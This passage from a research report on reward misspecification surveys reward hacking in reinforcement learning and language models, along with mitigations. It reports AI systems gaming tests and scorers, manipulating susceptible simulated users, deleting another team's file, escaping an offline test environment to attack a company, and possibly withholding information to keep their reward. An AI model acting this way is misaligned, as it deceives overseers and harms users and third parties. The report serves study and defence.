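Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment. Without discounting, this is because a bonus that is not a difference of potentials can add up to different amounts along two routes between the same pair of states. If the routes are otherwise almost equally good, that difference can make the worse one score higher. An improvised bonus may still do no harm in a particular environment.

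If the original reward favours the wrong policy, so does the reward produced by potential-based shaping. Shaping affects only how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as changing the agent's starting estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A poor choice of potentials therefore acts like poor starting estimates, which the agent can correct through experience.

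Designers often shape rewards without this protection. Knox reports that 13 of the 19 papers on self-driving cars used shaping. Of the eight he studied in detail, none used a recognised safe method, only two acknowledged that they were shaping, and one mentioned that it could do harm. In robotics, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes have come from simpler bonuses without the guarantee. Such bonuses can work, but the designer has to test whether they have changed the task.

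### When a different reward works better

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that designers should not reward exactly what they want and nothing else when an agent has limited ability to learn. They treated the choice of reward as a separate search problem. Let h be everything that happens while an agent learns, and F(h) the fitness that the designer assigns to it. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average F(h) when the agent learns from it.

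A real agent spends part of its life learning, and a reward other than F may help it learn faster. If the agent could work out the best policy at once, rewarding F itself would be hard to improve on.

The researchers tested this on an earlier version of the hunger and thirst task, in which each agent lived for 75,000 steps. They tried 3,240 reward functions and scored each by how often the agent avoided hunger. A function that gave a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 otherwise scored very badly. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and between 0.5 and 1 for not being hungry.

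The small penalties probably help because they make actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, which encourages it to explore. The difference of 0.04 between the two penalties also makes water attractive before the agent has learned that it needs water to eat. When this difference was much larger, agents spent more time free of thirst but ate less. P25's reward had a difference of 1.3 and gave a positive reward for staying hungry at the water.

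A second experiment put food in closed boxes. An agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 steps, so an agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from. The best reward function in the search gave hungry agents a slightly smaller penalty when they opened a box than at other times. These agents opened boxes throughout the foodless period and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared.

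These results do not justify a badly chosen reward. Singh and colleagues had an exact measure of fitness and used it to test thousands of reward functions on the agents that would learn from them, whereas most designers test a handful. The results from Singh and colleagues also fit the finding that a reward can suit one algorithm and fail with another, because the best reward makes up for the weaknesses of a particular learner. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues therefore describe choosing a reward as a way to mitigate an agent's limited computing power. In later experiments by Booth and colleagues, which compared 107 reward functions, two of the more modern algorithms did best with the plain measure of success.

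Booth and colleagues, like Knox, therefore recommend keeping two functions. The designer uses the first to define the goal and judge the result, and the second, which the designer can change freely, to help the agent learn. If one function serves both purposes, a rising score may mean only that the agent is collecting more bonuses.

### Does the designer know what to want?

Simon gave reasons to doubt the assumption, made so far in this report, that a designer's utility function exists before anyone tries to write it down. A person does not know how much he likes cheese until he has eaten some, so the consequences of a choice can change the values by which he judges it. Simon also argued that people generally have no set of weights for comparing different kinds of benefit. If designers form their preferences partly while writing the objective and looking at the results, there may be no fixed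 utility function for the objective to capture.

The objection is persuasive when a designer must trade one good thing for another. A doctor may decide how uneven a dose to accept in return for sparing healthy tissue only after looking through several radiotherapy plans. If the doctor had no view before then, it would be odd to call the weights in an earlier plan wrong.

The objection that designers' preferences are incomplete has much less force against cases like Krcah's tower. Krcah had not settled every question about what makes a good jump, but no view he was likely to reach would have favoured a creature that stood still. An objective can therefore fail even if the designer's preferences are incomplete. Suppose reflection could lead a designer to any of several utility functions. If another available candidate is better than the chosen one under all of them, the chosen one is a failure.

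For example, a design that scores 3 for speed and 3 for safety is worse than one that scores 4 for both, whatever weights the designer eventually gives them. There may not yet be an answer to whether a third design, with 9 for speed and 1 for safety, is better than either. Simon's method for choosing in such cases without weights is to set a minimum for each attribute and accept any option that meets them all.

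The minimum a designer will accept can also shift, since aspiration levels fall when good options are hard to find. A designer who accepts a mediocre robot after weeks of failed training may have learned what is possible, or may just have lowered his standards. If designer utility meant whatever the designer ends up approving, wearing him down would count as success. The term is useful only if it allows that the designer can be wrong about a result he has approved, for instance because he has not seen how the robot behaves on a slippery floor.

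If designers' preferences develop as they work, it makes sense to treat the first objective as a draft. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this kind of planned revision, which suits cases where early mistakes do little harm. When Krcah's poles somersaulted, he only had to run the simulator again. A designer who releases a system before revising its objective takes a larger risk, and has to weigh it against what they would learn from the release. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a sufficiently advanced agent might predict the revision and withhold information to keep its current reward.

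## What do tests and simulated users miss when language models are trained on them?

People who write software tests check a few properties of a program and rely on the programmer's good sense for the rest, but an optimiser has no such sense. GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing faulty programs, altered a program's code, ran human-written tests on each version, and used the number of tests passed as its fitness. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. According to Lehman and colleagues, the evolved repair returned an empty list every time.

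The tests checked that the output was in order, meaning that no number was larger than the one after it. An empty list passes because it has no numbers to be out of order. A rule against empty lists would not have been enough, since a program that returned 1, 2, 3 for every input would also pass. The tests also needed to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, which any human programmer would have assumed.

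In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the right answer stored in a file. After several generations, many clearly broken programs suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring code gave every program full marks. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

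The sorting test was too weak, and the program could access the answer files. Developers who train language models on automatic scores have run into both problems.

### Where the score comes from

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, often by having it attempt the same task several times. A scoring program gives each attempt a reward r, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In one common scheme, the weight given to attempt i out of n is its reward minus the average:

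Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

Attempts with a positive weight become more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. Many versions also rescale the weights.

For programming tasks, r is often 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. For essays or advice, a second language model can grade the answer against written instructions. For an agent that deals with customers, a language model can play the customer, and a program then checks, for example, whether the agent changed the right booking. These scores all serve the same purpose as GenProg's count of passed tests.

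*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys what these scores leave out. A program that checks only final answers gives a lucky guess with invented working the same reward as a sound derivation. A model used as a grader has blind spots and biases that the trained model can learn to exploit. Reward models trained on human preferences have similar weaknesses, which produced the rise and fall described earlier.

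A loophole does the most damage on tasks that the model cannot yet do honestly. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and training weights each attempt by its reward minus the average. Seven attempts are honest and fail, earning 0, while the eighth earns 1 by storing the expected answers to the test cases. The average reward is 1/8, so the cheating attempt gets a weight of +0.875 and each honest one gets −0.125. If four of the honest attempts had also passed, each of the five passing attempts would have had a weight of +0.375, and training would have strengthened honest work along with the cheat.

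An unreliable grader has the same effect. Suppose it accepts 95 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones.

| Share of answers that are right | Right answers rewarded, per 1,000 | Wrong answers rewarded, per 1,000 | Share of rewards that go to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | 84% |

In the bottom row, the grader still judges 90 percent of all answers correctly. A developer who looked only at its accuracy would not see that most rewards were going to wrong answers.

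### Loopholes in code and mathematics

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 30.4 percent of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. On a broad set of software tasks, it had cheated in 0.7 percent of 1,087 runs. METR thought the difference was probably because the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks.

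One of those tasks was to speed up a program that trains a language model, without changing the result. o3 cheated in all 21 runs, for instance by copying a model that had already been trained. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched the user's intentions, its answer was no each time. So o3 could apparently identify what the user wanted when asked, even though it had not acted on it.

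Instructions don't reliably prevent such behaviour. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a case from a 2026 METR study in which an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole even though the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text. The rules set out an intended route and prohibit certain actions. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models the institute examined tried to get round the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the task. In training, the same mistake would reward the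 model for a skill it had not used.

Mathematical searches have the same problem, even when the language model is not being trained. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the versions with the best scores. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. The user supplies the scoring code, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "fitness function".

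They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. Some flaws arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the code checked it only at certain points. For example, if a function must never be negative but the code tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at every one of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Drela's wings similarly performed well only at the speeds he had tested. Other loopholes came from scoring code that relied on cheap, unreliable language models.

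*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". This is easier than in most fields because the mathematician can usually state the exact condition and only has to check it properly, whereas nobody has an exact condition for good customer service.

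Faulty scoring code also led to a well-known false claim about the speed of AI-written code. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers examined the code and found errors. One program, claimed to be 150 times faster than the original, was about three times slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in some cases let programs avoid the check for correct results.

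Speed alone is a poor objective for code, because a program that skips the calculation will always be faster than one that performs it. Only the correctness check rules out such programs, and the more heavily a search rewards speed, the more a program can raise its score by evading that check.

### Customers who are too cooperative

An agent that talks to people cannot learn from a fixed list of right answers, because what it should do next depends on what the other person says. Hiring people for a very large number of practice conversations would be slow and expensive, so developers give a language model a short description of a person and a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes, and have it play the user.

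In the earlier notation, unrealistic behavior by a simulated user is an error in the model world P̂. If the simulated user also rates the conversation, an unrealistic rating is an error in the objective û.

Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with people on tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Scores from simulated users were lower than those from human users on hard tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones, so a developer couldn't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

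Simulated users also matched speakers of African American Vernacular English less well than speakers of Standard American English, and agents succeeded less often with the first group. Training against such simulated users could preserve that gap in success, because the score would barely reflect it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar in style, and they seldom showed realistic frustration or vagueness. Agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people, and the simulators gave more favourable ratings.

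An earlier experiment suggests that a language model can score much lower when its simulated user is more realistic. For *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues trained a model to write as human users do, then had it ask GPT-4o for help with mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o solved 74.6 percent of the problems when an ordinary assistant model played the user, but 57.4 percent when the trained model did. Both users were simulated, so the drop with real users might have been larger or smaller than 17 points.

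These studies tested finished agents. An agent trained against simulated users might do worse with people than the studies suggest, just as the scores of Ligot and Birattari's robot swarms were most inflated in the simulator used to design them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, some of whom were open to manipulation. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer could therefore read a large sample of conversations with ordinary users and see nothing wrong. The researchers decided which users would be susceptible, so the experiment doesn't show how often such manipulation happens in commercial training.

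### How often do current agents cheat?

The widest recent comparison of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan reports the share of runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

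| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent. The figures are too imprecise to rank the best models with certainty. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But uncertainty of that size can't explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

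Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent did what the request literally asked, and the request did not mention the other team. No faulty test led it to delete the file.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

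The spread shows that frequent cheating on these tasks is avoidable with current training methods. Rates also vary widely among models from the same company. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5.

### What a low rate can mean

The tracker can't show that OpenAI trained its models on better scores than its competitors did. One developer might have loopholes in one training task out of twenty but also train its model not to use them. Another might have loopholes in only one task out of a hundred, but let its model exploit every one and carry the habit into other work. The second developer's model could easily cheat more, even though it was trained on better scores.

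OpenAI had the lowest rates in December, but one of its environments had a serious loophole in the summer. In July 2026, four months before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was meant to be offline and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

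A low exploit rate may reflect better environments, either in training or in the test itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from information stored near the task. For the same models, simple security fixes to the test environments cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent, without lowering task success.

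Developers can also train models to do what the user evidently wants, even where the score would allow something else. Such a model should behave well when it meets a loophole that nobody anticipated. But the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks had more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. This would fit the example of the eight attempts, where cheating was rewarded most when honest work failed.

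The other agents a model works with can also affect reward hacking. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Told that work passing the visible tests is accepted, with an empty record | 33% |
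| Had seen a teammate's cheat accepted | 94% |
| Had seen an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat | 34% |
| New problem and empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |
| New problem and empty record, after seeing only an empty record earlier | 32% |

In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. Testing agents alone may therefore greatly underestimate how often they cheat in a team.

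These experiments leave some doubt about what counts as cheating. An agent that hears that work is accepted if it passes the visible tests, and then sees a teammate's shortcut accepted, might reasonably infer, as a new employee might, that the person in charge doesn't mind shortcuts. That explanation is less convincing for the agents that cheated after a reviewer had rejected the cheat.

Measured rates of cheating may also be low because the tests miss some of it. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automatic tool to search records of earlier tests for agents that had found answers in places they were not meant to look. People confirmed every successful case it reported, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others.

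A judge that reads the agent's written reasoning can also miss many cases. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites results for language-model judges that were allowed to wrongly flag 5 percent of honest runs. The judges caught 62 percent of the exploits when given the reasoning, and 44 percent when given only the actions. Suppose 100 runs out of 1,000 contain an exploit. A judge given only the actions would catch 44 of them, miss 56, and wrongly flag 45 honest runs. It would flag 8.9 percent of all runs, close to the true rate of 10 percent, but about half of those flags would be wrong.

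Cheating is harder to detect in long tasks. Meta's HackBench, a set of 169 records of AI agents doing research, tests whether a model can find the exact commands an agent used to cheat. Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that each record contains 264 commands on average and that typically only one is a cheat. The best model scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the cheating commands it found with how many of the commands it flagged were cheats.

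Hidden tests are meant to catch programs that have stored the answers to the visible tests, since these programs should fail on new ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that on programming problems, hidden tests added very little to what a model judge could detect. The judge worked well in unambiguous cases, which leaves open how to detect ambiguous ones.

Finding out how faulty the training scores were would require examining the training itself. People could check how many of the highest-reward attempts did what the task's designers intended. Two developers with the same rate on the tracker might get very different results.

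## How can the gap be found and narrowed?

To narrow the gap between a proxy and designer utility, a designer has to add information that the proxy lacks. Designers may remember which situations they had in mind when they wrote the objective, be able to judge ordinary behaviour, or know some of the ways to cheat. The methods below address flaws in the objective and differ mainly in which of these kinds of information they need. Adding noise to the simulator and running real-world trials address errors in the model, while choosing among finished solutions with different trade-offs helps when only the weights are in doubt.

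### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects the robot to encounter only grass and dirt, so she leaves lava out of her reward function. If the robot later encounters lava on the shortest route, it drives into it.

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that the reward led to good behaviour in the environments where she developed it, and assumes nothing about other environments. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and w a set of weights she might really have meant. Then

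P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief about w before seeing the reward. φ̃ lists how much of each feature, such as grass or dirt, the robot encounters in training when it follows w̃. w·φ̃ is therefore how good that behaviour would be if w were right. A larger β means more confidence in the designer's skill. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so the formula compares the one she chose with the alternatives.

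For example, suppose the robot can reach the target in training by crossing either 8 cells of dirt or 4 cells of grass. The penalty for dirt is 1 point per cell, and the designer wrote a reward that sends the robot over the dirt. If the true penalty for grass is 3 points per cell, the dirt route is worth −8 and the grass route −12. With β = 1, the chance that she would write a reward favouring dirt is then e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹²), or 98 percent. If the true penalty for grass is only 1 point, the chance is 2 percent. A robot that initially considered the two penalties equally likely should therefore be 98 percent sure that the penalty for grass is 3 points.

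Neither route contains lava, so lava's value is multiplied by zero everywhere in the calculation, and the robot remains as uncertain about that value as it was before. Suppose the robot considers values of +10, 0 and −10 per lava cell equally likely, and then has to choose between two new routes.

| Value of a lava cell | Direct route (2 dirt, 4 lava) | Detour (10 dirt) |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 38 | −10 |
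| 0, as in the written reward | −2 | −10 |
| −10 | −42 | −10 |
| Average | −2 | −10 |
| Worst case | −42 | −10 |

A robot that maximises its average reward still drives through the lava. It takes the detour only if its planning is also risk-averse, for instance if it chooses the route with the better worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other options, such as comparing each state with a fixed reference point.

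Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where it did substantially better than a planner that took the reward literally. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector and worked from raw readings that differed between terrains, but it still avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about certain cells, with one reporting grass and the other a target. The literal planner went to those cells, while the robot using the method chose a target on which both sensors agreed.

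A robot this cautious avoids lava because it is unfamiliar, but it will also avoid a new paved road for the same reason. Z(w) is also hard to calculate exactly, because that would require working out the robot's behaviour under every reward the designer might have written. Researchers therefore use a sample of those rewards or an approximation.

The method does not require measuring designer utility, but it assumes that the designer's reward produces good behaviour in the training environments. That assumption failed in the boat race, where the proxy produced bad behaviour in the game OpenAI had chosen it for. The formula would have counted circling in the lagoon as evidence of what the researchers wanted. Designers can make good behaviour in training more likely by writing a separate reward for each environment, which is easier than finding one that suits them all. *Simplifying Reward Design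 through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence, and reports less work for designers and better results.

Disagreement can also reveal where a reward is unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained several estimators of future reward and compared ratings from several simulated annotators. Where either group disagreed, the method gave the reward less weight. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in benchmark tasks. Singha assumes that large errors come with large disagreement. That is not always true, since the boat's score was a flawed reward even though nobody disagreed about how many points it had scored.

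### Staying close to known behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* starts from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in behaviour they have seen, as average speed does in normal traffic. The paper measures how well it does so as the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions the reference policy produces. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere.

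A new policy can therefore rely on the proxy only if it stays near familiar behaviour. Let μ₀ be the share of time that the reference policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less, and let μ be the same for the new policy. The chi-squared divergence measures how far apart they are:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

To see what this guarantees, rescale both rewards so that under the reference policy each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. If the new policy raises the average proxy reward by g, the first part rises by r·g. The remainder may fall, but the size of χ² limits how far. The result is

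change in true reward ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The right-hand side is positive only when g exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²). Suppose the reference policy spends 1 percent of its time in some unusual situation, and the new policy spends more. The table shows how much the proxy must rise, in standard deviations, before the true reward is certain to improve.

| Time in the unusual situation | χ² | Rise needed if r = 0.9 | Rise needed if r = 0.4 |
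|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 24.3 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

If the new policy does something that the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

*Correlated Proxies* recommends maximising the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². Developers of language models more often use the KL divergence, which increases very little for rare but extreme changes because of its logarithm. In Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed example, where one answer in 100,000 earns an enormous reward, the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, while the χ² divergence is about 100 million. Even if the proxy had a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, it would have to rise by more than 4,000 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement in the true reward, and it rises by fewer than 20.

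The paper also compares how much time policies spend in each situation, whereas the usual penalty compares only the actions they choose. Policies with similar actions can have very different results. For example, a slightly different turn of the wheel can put a car on the wrong road for the rest of its journey.

The researchers tested the penalty on versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks, on a language model, and on a small grid world. Training on the proxy without a penalty left the true reward below that of the reference policy in every case, while adding the χ² penalty raised it above that level. Penalties on actions alone were hard to set in some tasks, because a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also prevented much improvement.

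### Training against the worst case

The right-hand side of the inequality also gives the worst the new policy could do if the true reward were any function with correlation r to the proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy to make that worst case as good as possible, and compare this method with the χ² penalty on the same five tasks. The last two columns give the worst-case change from the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward.

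| Task | True reward, reference policy | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
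| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Worst-case training improved the true reward in all five tasks. The χ² penalty did better in three of them, but in the epidemic task its true reward was slightly below the reference policy's. Worst-case training also had a large advantage in the worst case, which is less surprising because that is what it optimises.

Every figure in the last two columns is negative, so neither method guaranteed an improvement in any task. The improvements happened because the true rewards were much more favorable than the worst ones the mathematics allows. The figures also exclude situations that the reference policy never entered, where the loss has no limit.

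The guarantee becomes stronger if the designer can list the attributes that matter. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the proxy's attributes, with unknown weights. The worst case was then an improvement of 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the epidemic task. When they allowed for attributes missing from the proxy, these figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Training against the worst weights protects somewhat against wrong weights, but much less against missing attributes.

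Both methods need a value for r, and a bad choice can be worse than not training. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 for worst-case training in each of four tasks. Only 13 of the 36 resulting policies had a higher true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic task, only the policies trained with 0.3 and 0.4 did.

The researchers chose r by the worst-case score, which requires no knowledge of the true reward, and their choices all beat the reference policy. But a larger r rules out more of the bad possibilities, so scores for different values of r are not strictly comparable. The researchers suggest estimating r by measuring the true reward in a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. This is often feasible, because people only have to judge ordinary situations. But it requires an acceptable reference policy, which Sims lacked when he set out to evolve walking.

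### Stopping early

If true reward rises and then falls as optimisation continues, a designer can try to stop before the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop that doesn't require observing the true reward.

A reward function for a finite task assigns a number to each combination of state and action, so it can be drawn as an arrow in a space with one dimension per combination. A policy is a point in the same space, and its coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each combination. Changing the policy raises its total reward if the point moves in a direction less than 90 degrees from the reward function's arrow.

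If the designer knows that the true reward's arrow lies within θ degrees of the proxy's, any movement less than 90 − θ degrees from the proxy's arrow must raise the true reward. At first the search can head almost straight along the proxy's arrow, but it has to turn aside as it runs into the limits of what the agent can do. The designer stops the search when its angle to the proxy's arrow reaches 90 − θ degrees. If θ is 30, for example, the search stops when it is moving at 60 degrees to the proxy's arrow.

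In the researchers' experiments, the rule always prevented a fall in true reward. But it stops early because it has to allow for every true reward within the angle, most of which would have permitted further progress. Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, which surprised the researchers.

The guarantee depends on θ, and a designer who underestimates θ may stop too late. Neth considers a simpler approach, in which the designer watches the results and stops when things get worse. He thinks this is plausible in public policy, where people may have an overall sense of whether things are improving even if they can't measure it. However, harm may appear only after a delay, or something other than the optimiser may have caused it. Both approaches require information about designer utility, and designers use proxies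 because that information is scarce.

### Changing the proxy along the way

A designer can also replace the proxy before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, replacing it regularly leads to the best possible state. Each round's proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource. The optimiser must leave all other attributes unchanged.

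For example, in the recommendation service described earlier, where the squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100, the lower an attribute's value, the higher its sensitivity.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Designer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After optimising revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After optimising engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

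Utility reaches its maximum after two rounds, although neither proxy includes more than two attributes. With a fixed proxy of revenue and engagement, utility eventually falls to 14.14.

Holding the other attributes constant is not enough if the proxy is badly chosen. Keeping diversity and well-being at 7 would use 98 of the 100 units, so the optimiser could not raise revenue and engagement. Utility would not fall below 16, but it could not rise either.

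Updating the proxy can also help when the optimiser is free to reduce the other attributes. Each update can start another short-run gain of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved under the conditions described earlier. The optimiser must also work slowly enough for people to update the proxy before the situation has moved too far, and it must not interfere with the updates.

Neth objects that these assumptions remove the reason for using a proxy. Different attributes enter the proxy at different times, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. Working out their sensitivities requires knowing the designer's utility. An optimiser also can't hold an attribute constant if nobody can measure it.

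The objection is strongest for attributes that nobody can measure, such as a recommendation service's long-term effect on a community. It is weaker when measurement is possible but expensive. In the example, the designer only has to know which attributes currently matter most and least, and how to trade one against the other. That is easier than writing a complete utility function in advance, and people who review a service every month may be able to do it roughly.

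### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Even when nobody can measure the true reward during use, a designer might notice that a policy is behaving strangely. Pan and colleagues built a test of this idea from their traffic and epidemic tasks. They trained 74 policies of various sizes, and one of the researchers labelled each as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. They left out ambiguous cases. A detector then had to identify the problematic policies without access to the true reward.

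The detector compared the policy being tested with a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized model that people had found acceptable. At regular intervals, it compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the same situation. The researchers tried two standard measures of the difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, and summarised each run by the average difference or by its range.

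The AUROC reported for each detector is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect detector gives 100 percent.

| Flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
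| Merging traffic, restricted scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic at a bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. The detector based on the range of Hellinger distances was best at finding the epidemic policies that ignored political cost, but it did little better than chance on one of the traffic tasks. A designer with a new task would need labelled policies from that task to know which detector to trust.

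The tests used few policies. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so one pair changes the score by almost 5 points. Better detectors may also exist, since Pan and colleagues offered these as a starting point.

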